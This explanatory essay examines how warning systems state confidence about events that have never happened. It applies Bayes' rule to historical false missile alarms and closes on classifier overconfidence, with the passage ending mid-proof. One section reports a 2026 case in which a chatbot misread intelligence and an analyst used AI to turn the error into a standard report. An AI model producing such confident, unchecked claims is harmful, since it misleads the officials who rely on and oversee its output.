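# How AI alerting systems should express confidence about unprecedented catastrophic events

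## What an alert says, and how to work out a probability from it

An alerting system watches for a particular kind of event and warns people when one appears to be under way. Examples include smoke detectors, earthquake networks, programs that look for intruders on a computer network, and the satellites and radars that Russia and the United States use to watch for missile attacks. Many of these systems attach a statement of confidence to the alarm, such as a word, a grade or a percentage. If the event is common, users can check how reliable the statement is by counting how often alarms turn out to be real. Nobody can do that for an event that has never happened, a problem missile-warning crews have faced since about 1960. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, but their equipment has reported one at a high confidence level.

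One such report came on 26 September 1983, at the Soviet command centre for early-warning satellites, when the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a screen that falsely showed missile launches from the United States. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), an interview thirty years later, the system gave the reliability of the alert as "highest". That rating leaves unclear what was reliable, and retellings differ. In TIME's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), Petrov recalls "the highest degree of certainty" that rockets were on the way. Imbrie and Buchanan, in *Hitting the Books*, an extract from their 2021 book on AI and security, write that the computer had its highest level of confidence that a nuclear attack was under way. It is one claim that the alert is sound, another that a rocket is in flight, and another that a war has begun, and good evidence for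 one may be poor evidence for the next.

### The software behind the label

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that in 1983 a computer algorithm processed the satellite data and raised the alarm. Petrov told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checkpoints. This suggests rule-based software, in which programmers fix the tests in advance and a signal passes or fails each one.

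Newer systems add classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also reports that a Pentagon unit plans tools to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Language models, which generate text, could also draft the assessment, including the words that express confidence.

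All of these detectors produce a score, which is a number or grade computed from the input. The score might be the number of tests passed for rule-based software, a number between 0 and 1 for a classifier, or a phrase such as "high confidence" for a language model. A score is not necessarily a probability, even if it lies between 0 and 1. The stated confidence is the level of certainty that people see in the alert, and it may be the raw score or something that designers have derived from it.

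### Four readings of "highest"

The grade may describe how closely the signal matches a template of what a real launch should look like to the sensor. Judging from the checkpoints, this is probably closest to what the Soviet software computed. The order of steps in the Russian system also suggests this. The War Zone's *Take A Rare Look Inside Russia's Doomsday Ballistic Missile Warning System* describes a ground centre that assesses the reliability of the satellite data before the automated warning follows. Agahi mentions a more recent version of the idea, in which software would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. An operator learns from a close match that the signal looks like a launch, but not how many other things look like one. Sunlight probably caused the 1983 false alarm. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000)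 argues that high clouds had reflected it into the satellite's sensors.

"Highest" may instead describe how rarely the system errs, which takes two numbers to express. The hit rate is the share of real events for which the system raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when there is no event, per day or per case examined. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, use this pair to describe the performance of any alarm that is either on or off. Neither figure means much without the other, because designers can usually raise the hit rate by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

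Physicists who search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time from colliding stars and black holes, publish false-alarm rates for their alerts. LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's *Data Analysis* sets the threshold for an automatic preliminary alert at two false alarms per day, and for one class of "significant" alert at one per six months. At the stricter threshold, noise alone would produce a qualifying candidate about twice a year. This rate is not the probability that a particular candidate is noise, which also depends on how often signals from real collisions reach the detectors. The LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA glossary defines the false-alarm rate as a frequency, with units of one over time, whereas a probability has no units.

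A grade could also measure how strongly the alarm favours the event over its absence. The likelihood ratio measures this by how many times more probable the alarm is if the event is real than if it is not. The term easily confuses newcomers, because in ordinary speech the "likelihood" of an attack is its probability, whereas statisticians mean the probability of the evidence if the attack is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls this terminology "unfortunate, but now unavoidable".

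An operator mostly wants to know the probability that the event is happening, given that the alarm has sounded. Statisticians call this the posterior probability, and call the probability before taking the alarm into account the prior probability. Manzey and colleagues call the posterior the positive predictive value, and suggest that operators learn it more or less accurately through experience. But if the event has never happened, every alarm they have experienced was false. The posterior is the only reading of "highest" that would justify telling a head of state that an attack is almost certainly under way. Unlike the other readings, it can't be calculated from the signal and the detector's error rates alone, because it also depends on the prior.

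Replacing the word with a number does not settle which meaning is intended. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, recounts that in October 1960 signals from an American radar at Thule, Greenland, indicated a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent. The figure could mean that the echoes matched a template almost perfectly, that the equipment raised no alarm on 99.9 percent of days without an attack, or that there was a 99.9 percent chance of war. Gravitational-wave astronomers distinguish such quantities. Besides the false-alarm rate, they compute p_astro, the estimated probability that a signal has an astrophysical source. GWSkyNet, a machine-learning classifier that distinguishes signals from noise, produces a separate score, which the LSC-Virgo-KAGRA Collaboration's *GWSkyNet Output Guide* describes as complementary to the other two figures.

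### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule connects these quantities. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it is not: a probability of 75 percent is odds of 3 to 1. In this form, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states it, the whole calculation is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

An alarm's likelihood ratio is its hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate, provided both refer to the same unit, such as a day.

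A prior usually starts from a base rate, which is how often the event occurs in a defined set of past cases. A fire service can get one from its records. An unprecedented event has no useful base rate, so its prior must come from elsewhere. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, which applies the rule to warning signals, treats probability as a degree of belief and says the figures "may be fuzzy" where the evidence is thin. In the example that follows, the prior is an assumption.

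Suppose a warning system judges once a day whether there is an attack. Its hit rate is 0.99, and it raises a false alarm on 1 quiet day in 1,000. The alarm sounds on a day when the probability of an attack, before the alarm, was 1 in 100,000, or about one attack in 274 years.

likelihood ratio = 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990

prior odds = 1 to 99,999

posterior odds = 990 to 99,999, or about 1 to 101

posterior probability = 990 ÷ (990 + 99,999) = 0.0098, or about 1 percent

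Counting days gives the same answer. In 100,000 days, we would expect one attack, which the system almost certainly detects, and about 100 false alarms. When an operator hears an alarm, the chance that it is real is therefore about 1 in 101.

The alarm is still strong evidence, because it makes an attack nearly a thousand times more probable than it was the day before. Arbital recommends thinking in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. On a base-ten scale, the prior odds are about −5, the alarm contributes almost +3, and the sum is about −2, or odds of 1 to 100. Even odds would have required evidence worth +5. The system is also right on 99.9 percent of quiet days, so its maker could print "99.9 percent" on the alert even though the probability of an attack was 1 percent.

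The result surprises most people. Guessing far too high because one ignores the base rate is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives a medical example. A test is right 99 percent of the time for both the sick and the healthy, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of being ill. This is about the same as the probability for the missile detector, because the medical test gives false positives ten times as often but the disease is ten times as common as the attack. The same arithmetic applies to cars, where Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, found that even sensitive alarms with few false alarms can leave the probability of a collision quite low, because collisions are rare.

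### What would make the alarm believable

Changing one assumption at a time shows where the weakness lies.

| Assumptions | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The example as given | 990 | 0.98% |
| Hit rate raised to 1.00 | 1,000 | 0.99% |
| Hit rate lowered to 0.50 | 500 | 0.50% |
| One false alarm in 10,000 days | 9,900 | 9% |
| One false alarm in about 277 years | 99,999 | 50% |
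| One false alarm in about 27,400 years | 9.9 million | 99% |
| Prior of 1 in 1,000 days | 990 | 50% |
| Prior of 1 in 1,000,000 days | 990 | 0.10% |

Even a perfect detection rate does little to raise the probability that an alert is real. Axelsson came to the same conclusion about computer security, using the example of a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Even if the software caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for two in three alarms to be real. At that false-alarm rate, cutting the detection rate from 100 to 70 percent lowers the share of alarms that are real only from 66 to 58 percent.

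For the missile example, an even chance that the alarm is real requires a false alarm rate of about one in 277 years. Demonstrating that rate by running the system seems impractical. If a detector runs for a given period without a false alarm, we can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about three false alarms per period of that length. Showing a rate of one in 277 years would therefore take about 830 years without a false alarm. The Soviet satellite system, by Podvig's account, formally entered service in December 1982, nine months before the false alarm. Engineers can shorten the wait by replaying old recordings or running many copies at once, but the claim then depends on those tests resembling future conditions.

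Assuming one judgement a day is also a simplification, and an error rate means little without its unit. A detector that decides once a second makes about 86 million decisions in 1,000 days, so one false alarm in that time is one error in 86 million decisions. If its supplier advertised an error rate of one in a million decisions, the crew would get a false alarm about every twelve days.

The probability also depends on which event is being estimated, because launches are far more common than attacks. The War Zone reports from official figures that the Russian system had detected more than 2,000 ballistic missile launches and about 1,000 space launches by its fiftieth anniversary in 2021, with more than 90 launches of either kind in the preceding year. If the detector in the example responds to any launch, and launches occur on one day in four, the prior odds of a launch are 1 to 3. The alarm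 raises them to 330 to 1, a probability of 99.7 percent. The same alarm is nearly worthless as evidence of an attack, because it also sounds on about a quarter of the days without one. Its likelihood ratio for an attack is about 4, which raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 25,000. Real systems do better than this by using a rocket's origin and direction, but a grade of "highest" could still be correct about a launch and be very weak evidence of an attack.

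Petrov's reasons for doubt, as Podvig reports them, correspond closely to the terms of the rule. Petrov thought an attack out of the blue unlikely even in a tense autumn, which is a low prior. The system was new and false alarms were known to happen, which is a high false-alarm rate. He also thought a real American attack would not consist of a handful of missiles, which affects the likelihood ratio because the alarm showed only five. If only 1 real attack in 100 would look like that, while false alarms typically did, the ratio in the example would drop from 990 to about 10, and the probability of an attack to about 1 in 10,000. Petrov's own figure was much higher. The BBC reports that he put the odds at 50-50, which with the example's detector would imply a prior of about 1 in 1,000 for that night. He was recalling a judgement, not a calculation, but the gap gives some idea of how much the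 answer depends on the prior, which the sensors don't measure.

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the cases given a 70 percent probability occur. A stated probability of 1 percent would be hard to check this way. In the example, an alarm sounds about once in 1,000 days, so collecting 100 alarms, of which one should be real if the figure is right, would take more than 270 years.

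### Three grades of "unprecedented"

An unprecedented event is one of a kind that has never occurred, or that does not appear in the alerting system's records. The definition covers situations in which different parts of the probability calculation lack data.

Some events, such as a nuclear missile attack on a nuclear-armed state, have never happened anywhere, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a base rate or a hit rate. Engineers can test parts of a warning system, and thousands of launches have shown that satellites and radars detect rockets. But engineers can only extrapolate from tracking one rocket at a time to tracking hundreds while the equipment itself is under attack.

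Other events have happened before, but the system in question has never observed one. For example, conventional ballistic missiles have hit cities in several wars, but a new warning centre in a country that stayed out of those wars has never detected one heading towards it. Its designers can use a base rate from elsewhere if they are willing to argue that the cases are comparable, and they may be able to run the software on recordings from abroad. The centre's hit rate with its own sensors and in its own surroundings is still untested.

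Some events have occurred within the system's record, but too rarely to give a reliable hit rate. If a detector has caught three events out of three, its true hit rate could still be as low as 37 percent by the same 95 percent standard. It would have to catch 299 events in a row to establish the hit rate of 0.99 assumed in the example.

A single system may face more than one of these situations at once. When gravitational-wave researchers planned their alerts for 2019, they expected between one black hole merger a month and one a week. LIGO-Virgo's *Public Alerts* (2019) listed the rate of collisions between a neutron star and a black hole as "Uncertain, estimates include zero", and the rate of other short-lived signals as "Unknown". The planners aimed for about 10 percent of all alerts to be false, and warned that the share could be higher for individual types. An astronomer who applied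 the overall figure to an alert of a type never yet observed would have based their confidence in it on the expected black hole mergers.

The false-alarm rate is the only term in the calculation that can be estimated from experience, because days without the event are plentiful whatever kind of event a system is built to detect. Experience can establish rates down to perhaps one false alarm every few decades, and much of that experience comes from missile-warning systems.

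## False alarms that reported a catastrophe as fact

The fullest public record of false missile warnings comes from the United States in 1979 and 1980, when equipment at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that assesses missile warnings, repeatedly showed Soviet attacks that were not happening. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained the causes and counted how often the system had signaled a possible attack.

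### Conference calls about possible attacks

Satellites first picked up the heat of a rocket motor, and the system compared it with earlier recordings of Soviet missiles. Some minutes later, ground radars tracked the object. When the data were ambiguous, duty officers at four command posts joined a "missile display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff joined a "threat assessment conference". A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president.

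| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, to evaluate a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine calls mostly reflect normal operations. Officers held them when a sensor had picked up a harmless physical event, or when someone had changed a sensor's position or set-up. The calls about possible threats are closer to a count of false alarms. There were 78 in 1979, about one every five days, and 69 in early 1980, about one every two or three days. The increase does not show that the equipment got worse, because more Soviet testing would have had the same effect. The figures also depend on the officers, since a more cautious crew would hold more calls about the same signals.

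Computer faults are largely missing from the counts. NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own computers before June 1980, and its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that such messages might occur two or three times a year. The two years may not have been unusual. On 21 June 1978 a computer mistake in a radar system led to a seven-minute threat assessment call. Odom noted in a White House memo, *Daily Report Item* (1978), that it was already the third such call that year.

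The false-alarm rate therefore depends on what we count as an alarm. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is one every 137 days. With the prior and hit rate from the earlier example, a threat assessment conference would raise the probability of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 740. Nobody had convened a missile attack conference by October 1980. But even if we count from 1960, twenty years without a false one is only enough to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, rates above about one in seven years. At that rate, the probability of an attack after a missile attack conference would be about 2 percent.

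The causes of false alarms fall into four groups. In a sensor error, an instrument responds to something it wasn't built to detect. In a data error, false information enters after the sensors, in the computers or communication lines. A human error is a wrong action, such as sending the wrong message. In an interpretation error, people or software draw the wrong conclusion from correct observations. Some false alarms involve more than one of these errors.

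### Simulated missiles, November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and a backup command post in Maryland showed a massive Soviet nuclear strike, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, according to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House papers that includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter.

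A missile count on a screen doesn't show how certain the warning is. NORAD headquarters expressed its confidence separately, sending "confidence assessments" as well as warning messages, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office. In these assessments, people judged what the machines had reported. In the late 1970s the Pentagon counted seven false alarms since its first large warning radar began operating in 1960, and NORAD's assessed confidence was "no" in all seven. If that count includes the Greenland alarm of October 1960, NORAD had no confidence that an attack was under way, even though, by Wright's account, the signals indicated one with 99.9 percent certainty.

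In November 1979, test software simulating a Soviet missile attack was running on NORAD's computers, and its output passed into the live warning display for reasons that nobody fully established. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated, and in March 1980 he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The sensors were working normally, so it was at least a data error. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and the story is still usually told that way, but National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a guide to the declassified documents, calls this a distortion.

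Any confidence grade based on how closely a signal resembles an attack can be too high when the data are simulated. Programmers had written the software to imitate an attack, so a close match was to be expected.

The sensor data exposed the error. Some of the sensors sent data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. By Brown's account, officers there noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. The threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that there was no attack. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, as had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear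 war, without the president on board.

NORAD had seen the danger of testing on the live system and asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, NORAD got a separate $16 million test facility.

### A faulty chip, May and June 1980

The first of the following summer's alarms, none of which involved tests, came on 28 May 1980 and lasted six seconds. A display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles, and one at the backup command post showed 9,000. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, says that nobody took any alert action because the display was so brief.

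The second alarm began at SAC at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and then, within seconds, 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first display, the screen showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's screen stayed clear for twelve minutes and then showed 200 missiles. Soon afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed.

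To check its communication lines, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty integrated circuit, which cost 46 cents, caused the false alarm by replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so the command posts received different numbers. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and showed nothing unusual, and the staff had no display of what they were sending out.

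Hart and Goldwater found that the command posts recognised the error within minutes because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the sequence expected of an attack, and different posts were seeing different things. Random errors of this kind are easier to recognise than a realistic simulation. The alert still lasted over half an hour, partly because the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This higher-level conference prompted Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

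NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, which recurred on 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and crews started their engines again. Engineers had installed a program to detect a repeat of the error, but it failed to do so. This time, according to the Department of Defense memo, NORAD immediately assessed "no confidence" in the displays, and the alert at SAC ended 17 minutes after the first false reading. In later tests, NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again.

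Stated confidence gained a formal role after the fault. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, records that SAC would no longer alert its forces on a display alone, but would wait for NORAD to report sufficient confidence in the system or for data directly from the sensors. NORAD also stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages. GAO considered the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, but in 1985 it told Congress that NORAD was still reporting false events.

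### Space debris and sunlight

The other two threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 began with real events. On 3 October 1979, a radar in the north-western United States detected the body of an old rocket about to fall out of orbit. The system reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon and predicted where it would land. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon woke William Odom, a White House military assistant, who wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

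NORAD kept repeating over the line that it had "high confidence in the system". This may have meant only that the radar was working properly, and a working radar could still have been tracking a falling rocket body. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with "high confidence". That report was accurate about the track, but the object was also a piece of debris. On 3 October, no second radar confirmed the missile, and the predicted time of impact was passing without an impact.

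The alarm that Petrov's system graded "highest" on 26 September 1983 was also probably a sensor error. The system reported one launch at first and eventually five. Forden and colleagues attribute the alarm to sunlight reflected off high clouds, and they reconstruct the geometry. The satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. A line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana, would have continued almost exactly to the sun.

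Soviet engineers had chosen this low viewing angle so that the satellite would look through a great deal of atmosphere, which absorbs reflected sunlight that might resemble a rocket's exhaust. High clouds, however, lie above much of that atmosphere. Clouds normally scatter light in all directions, but at this angle the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up near the autumn equinox so that the clouds acted as mirrors and produced an unusually strong reflection. As different clouds caught the light, the system reported more launches. Because the same condition produced all five reports, the later ones added little evidence to the first.

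Forden and colleagues call the explanation a guess, but it fits what the Soviet Union apparently did the next year, when it began using a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a different angle. At least one of the two views would then always be free of reflections. No official Soviet inquiry confirming the cause is public.

Accounts of what happened in the control room conflict in several places:

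- **What Petrov did.** Forden and colleagues write that he took no action. In the BBC interview, Petrov recalled telephoning army headquarters to report a malfunction.
- **Whether the warning depended on him.** In the popular version, the alarm went no further than his desk. Forden and colleagues think the system may have passed it automatically to the General Staff, whose officers were calling him for more information.
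- **Why he doubted it.** Forden and colleagues give only the small number of missiles, one of the three reasons that Podvig reports. Petrov also told the BBC that radar operators had seen no missiles, although his instructions were to rely on the computer.

In the American cases, the NORAD crews had sensor displays that contradicted the alarm almost from the beginning, but Petrov told the BBC that he knew he had been right only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened. His doubts came mostly from his expectations about how a war would start, so a false alarm that showed hundreds of missiles might have given him much less reason to disbelieve it.

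### Rockets that were really flying

Sensors can contribute to a false alarm even when they work correctly. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during troop training, and American sensors correctly detected them. The system calculates a "threat fan" for every missile it tracks, which is the range of places where the missile could come down. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, which led to a threat assessment conference. The calculation may have been sound, but the missile was not heading for North America. GAO expected such false indications to recur, reasoning that no system can cover every exception.

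The best-known error of interpretation happened on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, off Norway's northern coast, to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar detected the rocket, whose early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile could have been the start of an attack meant to blind Russian radars. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the device that connects the president to military commanders, for the first time. It is not publicly known how much confidence the Russian system expressed.

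Within minutes, Russian officers could see from the rocket's course that it was not heading for Russia. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. Without it, the crew did not know that a research rocket from northern Norway had a far higher prior probability than usual that day, and a better radar could not have told them. Some analysts still regard the incident as one of the closest approaches to a nuclear launch, while others think the warning system handled it properly and Yeltsin's remark made it sound more serious than it was.

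### "This is not a drill"

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent people in the state a phone alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, with instructions to take shelter and the words "This is not a drill." No sensor had detected anything. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US emergency alerts, investigated how the false alert happened.

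A supervisor had started an unannounced exercise at a shift change by playing a recorded call, supposedly from the military. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise", but it also contained the sentence "This is not a drill." One employee said he had heard that sentence but not the word "exercise", and believed the attack was real. He selected the live alert on his computer and confirmed that he wanted to send it. The software did not require a second person's approval.

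This was a human error that began with the employee's misunderstanding, and the poorly written exercise contributed to it. People who received the message could not have known this. The message presented an attack as fact because whoever wrote it in advance had assumed that an official would send it only after confirming the attack.

The military told Hawaii officials within a few minutes that there was no missile, but the correction did not reach people's phones until 38 minutes after the alert. The agency had a ready-made message for an attack but none for a false alarm, so staff had to write one and work out whether they were permitted to send it. Unlike the people who received the NORAD alarms, the public could not talk to the people checking the alert and had to wait for the correction.

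### An earthquake that no one felt, December 2025

Missile warning is unusual because the event it is meant to detect never happens. Engineers can check alerts from ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) earthquake warning system on the West Coast, against real earthquakes, which occur regularly. Even so, on 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Warnings went out through the national emergency alert system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems.

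The software had based this conclusion on data from five seismometers near the border between California and Nevada. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes the false readings from three stations to faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, those from the fourth to a malfunctioning seismometer, and those from the fifth, in an urban area, to local noise. Such noise is common at urban stations but rarely strong enough to matter.

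The false report of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake came mostly from a data error, along with one faulty sensor and one that responded to the wrong thing. Three of the five stations' false readings had a common source, so together the stations were weaker evidence of an earthquake than they seemed. The software had safeguards against signals of this kind, but USGS says they "proved insufficient in this case". The magnitude also looked like a measurement, and readers could not tell from it whether the stations were working.

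The error would have been obvious near Carson City almost at once, because an earthquake of that size causes strong shaking within seconds. A false missile warning can take much longer to disprove. Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes, and a government that waits to see whether one lands loses the option of acting before the impact.

### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

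In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. US forces had made plans to intercept the ship. According to the CNN report, as reprinted by nuclear-news (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board it and military aircraft were already in the air.

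The error began when an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications, misinterpreted them, and misidentified the material. The analyst didn't catch the mistake and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

The published account mentions no percentage or confidence grade, but the report's format may have signaled confidence instead. Military officials trust standard intelligence reports because they expect trained analysts to have checked the evidence, and a language model can reproduce the format without the checking. After the second use of AI, a reader could no longer tell from the report's appearance that its central claim had come from a chatbot. In 1979 and 1980, by contrast, the warning screens also had indicators for the individual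 sensors, so officers could see that the sensors had detected nothing.

Officials found the mistake only when they examined the origins of the report shortly before the planned boarding. They have not made public how long the report had circulated by then or what the ship was really carrying. The story comes from four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that the US command responsible for the region did not immediately comment. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, but officials had taken the claim seriously enough to prepare to board the ship.

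### How far the record can be trusted

Secrecy is the most obvious problem. Several of the American documents still have large deletions, and false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 remained almost unknown for decades. The National Security Archive could not say whether there were significant incidents in the years that followed. The Soviet record is even thinner, and the 1983 case rests largely on Petrov's memory and on outside analysis. The absence of known false alarms in a given period or country is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

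Even official sources disagree on basic points. GAO lists the alarm of 6 June 1980 as a threat assessment conference, which would make five in the two years. Brown's memo and the NORAD talking paper describe only a missile display conference, and the figures in the Senate report imply the same. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert in November 1979, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered additional alert measures for any nuclear forces. Brown had better access to the facts but also a reason to be reassuring.

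The most dramatic stories get retold, and they change in the retelling. Robert Gates, later US defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning with news of some 250 Soviet missiles. In a second call, Odom put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other systems showed no launches. Gates attributes the false alarm to exercise tapes, so the National Security Archive's guide dates the call to 9 November 1979. But PBS puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour much better, since the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Gates may have combined the two incidents.

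Accounts of the October 1960 alarm have changed too. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes dozens of incoming missiles and a maximum alert at NORAD, while the National Security Archive says that people quickly understood the report to be false. The moonrise and the 46-cent chip are easy to remember, but the 147 calls about possible threats in 1979 and early 1980, most of which left no story, are better evidence of how often the system was wrong. A week after the November alarm, Marshall Shulman, an adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote in a State Department (1979) memo that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

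The record also contains only false alarms that ended without a war, so it is weak evidence that people reliably catch the machines' mistakes. Brown assured Carter that human safeguards had worked, and officers did reach the right answer in all seven threat assessment conferences held between January 1978 and June 1980, as counted in the Odom memo and the Senate report. But by the 95 percent standard used earlier, seven correct judgements out of seven are compatible with an error rate as high as 35 percent. All seven conferences also took place in peacetime. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same alarms could have been more dangerous during a crisis or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests.

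## Why classifiers and language models are sure about things they have never seen

The software behind the Soviet alarm of 1983 tested each signal for a fixed series of features of a rocket launch, and sunlight on high clouds apparently had enough of them to pass. A modern classifier learns its tests from labelled examples, but it too can choose only among the explanations its designers listed. If the list is "missile", "aircraft" and "satellite", the classifier must label a reflection as one of the three. The score measures how much better one listed explanation fits the input than the others do, so it can be very high even when none fits well.

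The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule compares the probability of the signal if there is a missile with its probability if there isn't. The second probability has to cover reflections, faulty chips, stray test software and causes that nobody has thought of, and the training data have few or no examples of these.

### From raw outputs to percentages

A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Training adjusts their settings until the network's outputs match the training examples. A network used as a classifier computes one raw output per class, which can be any positive or negative number. Most classifiers then convert the raw outputs into percentages with a formula called softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw output and divides each result by the sum of the results.

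| Raw outputs | e to the power of each | Softmax percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 7.39, 2.72, 1 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 10, 5, 0 | 22,026, 148, 1 | 99.3%, 0.7%, 0.005% |

The second row is the first multiplied by five. The classes stay in the same order, but the top class goes from a modest lead to near certainty.

Softmax converts a classifier's raw outputs into percentages that always add up to 100, which leaves nothing for "none of these". Only the differences between the raw outputs matter, so outputs of −98, −99 and −100 give the top class 67 percent, the same as outputs of 2, 1 and 0. Very low outputs for every class might be a sign that the input is unfamiliar, but the percentages would not show it.

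With the usual training method, the percentages estimate the probability of each class only for inputs from the same source as the training data and in the same proportions. Suppose engineers train a detector on equal numbers of simulated attacks and quiet days. This builds in a prior of one half, so a well-calibrated score of 99.9 percent means the evidence favors an attack by 999 to 1. If we replace that prior with the 1 in 100,000 from the earlier example, the same evidence gives a probability of about 1 percent.

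### Certainty far from the training data

An out-of-distribution input differs in source or kind from the model's training data. A classifier should ideally become less confident as inputs become less like that data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a very common type of network, confidence eventually rises towards 100 percent as inputs move further from the data.

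The theorem is about networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off. A network has a finite number of units, so their on-off patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside any one region the whole network is a single linear function:

raw outputs = V × input + a

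Here V is a table of weights with one row for each class, and a is a list of constants. If no region's table contains two identical rows, then for almost any input x, the network's confidence in some class tends to 1 as x is multiplied by a larger and larger factor α.

The proof has three steps:

1. As α grows, the input moves along a straight line away from zero. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there.
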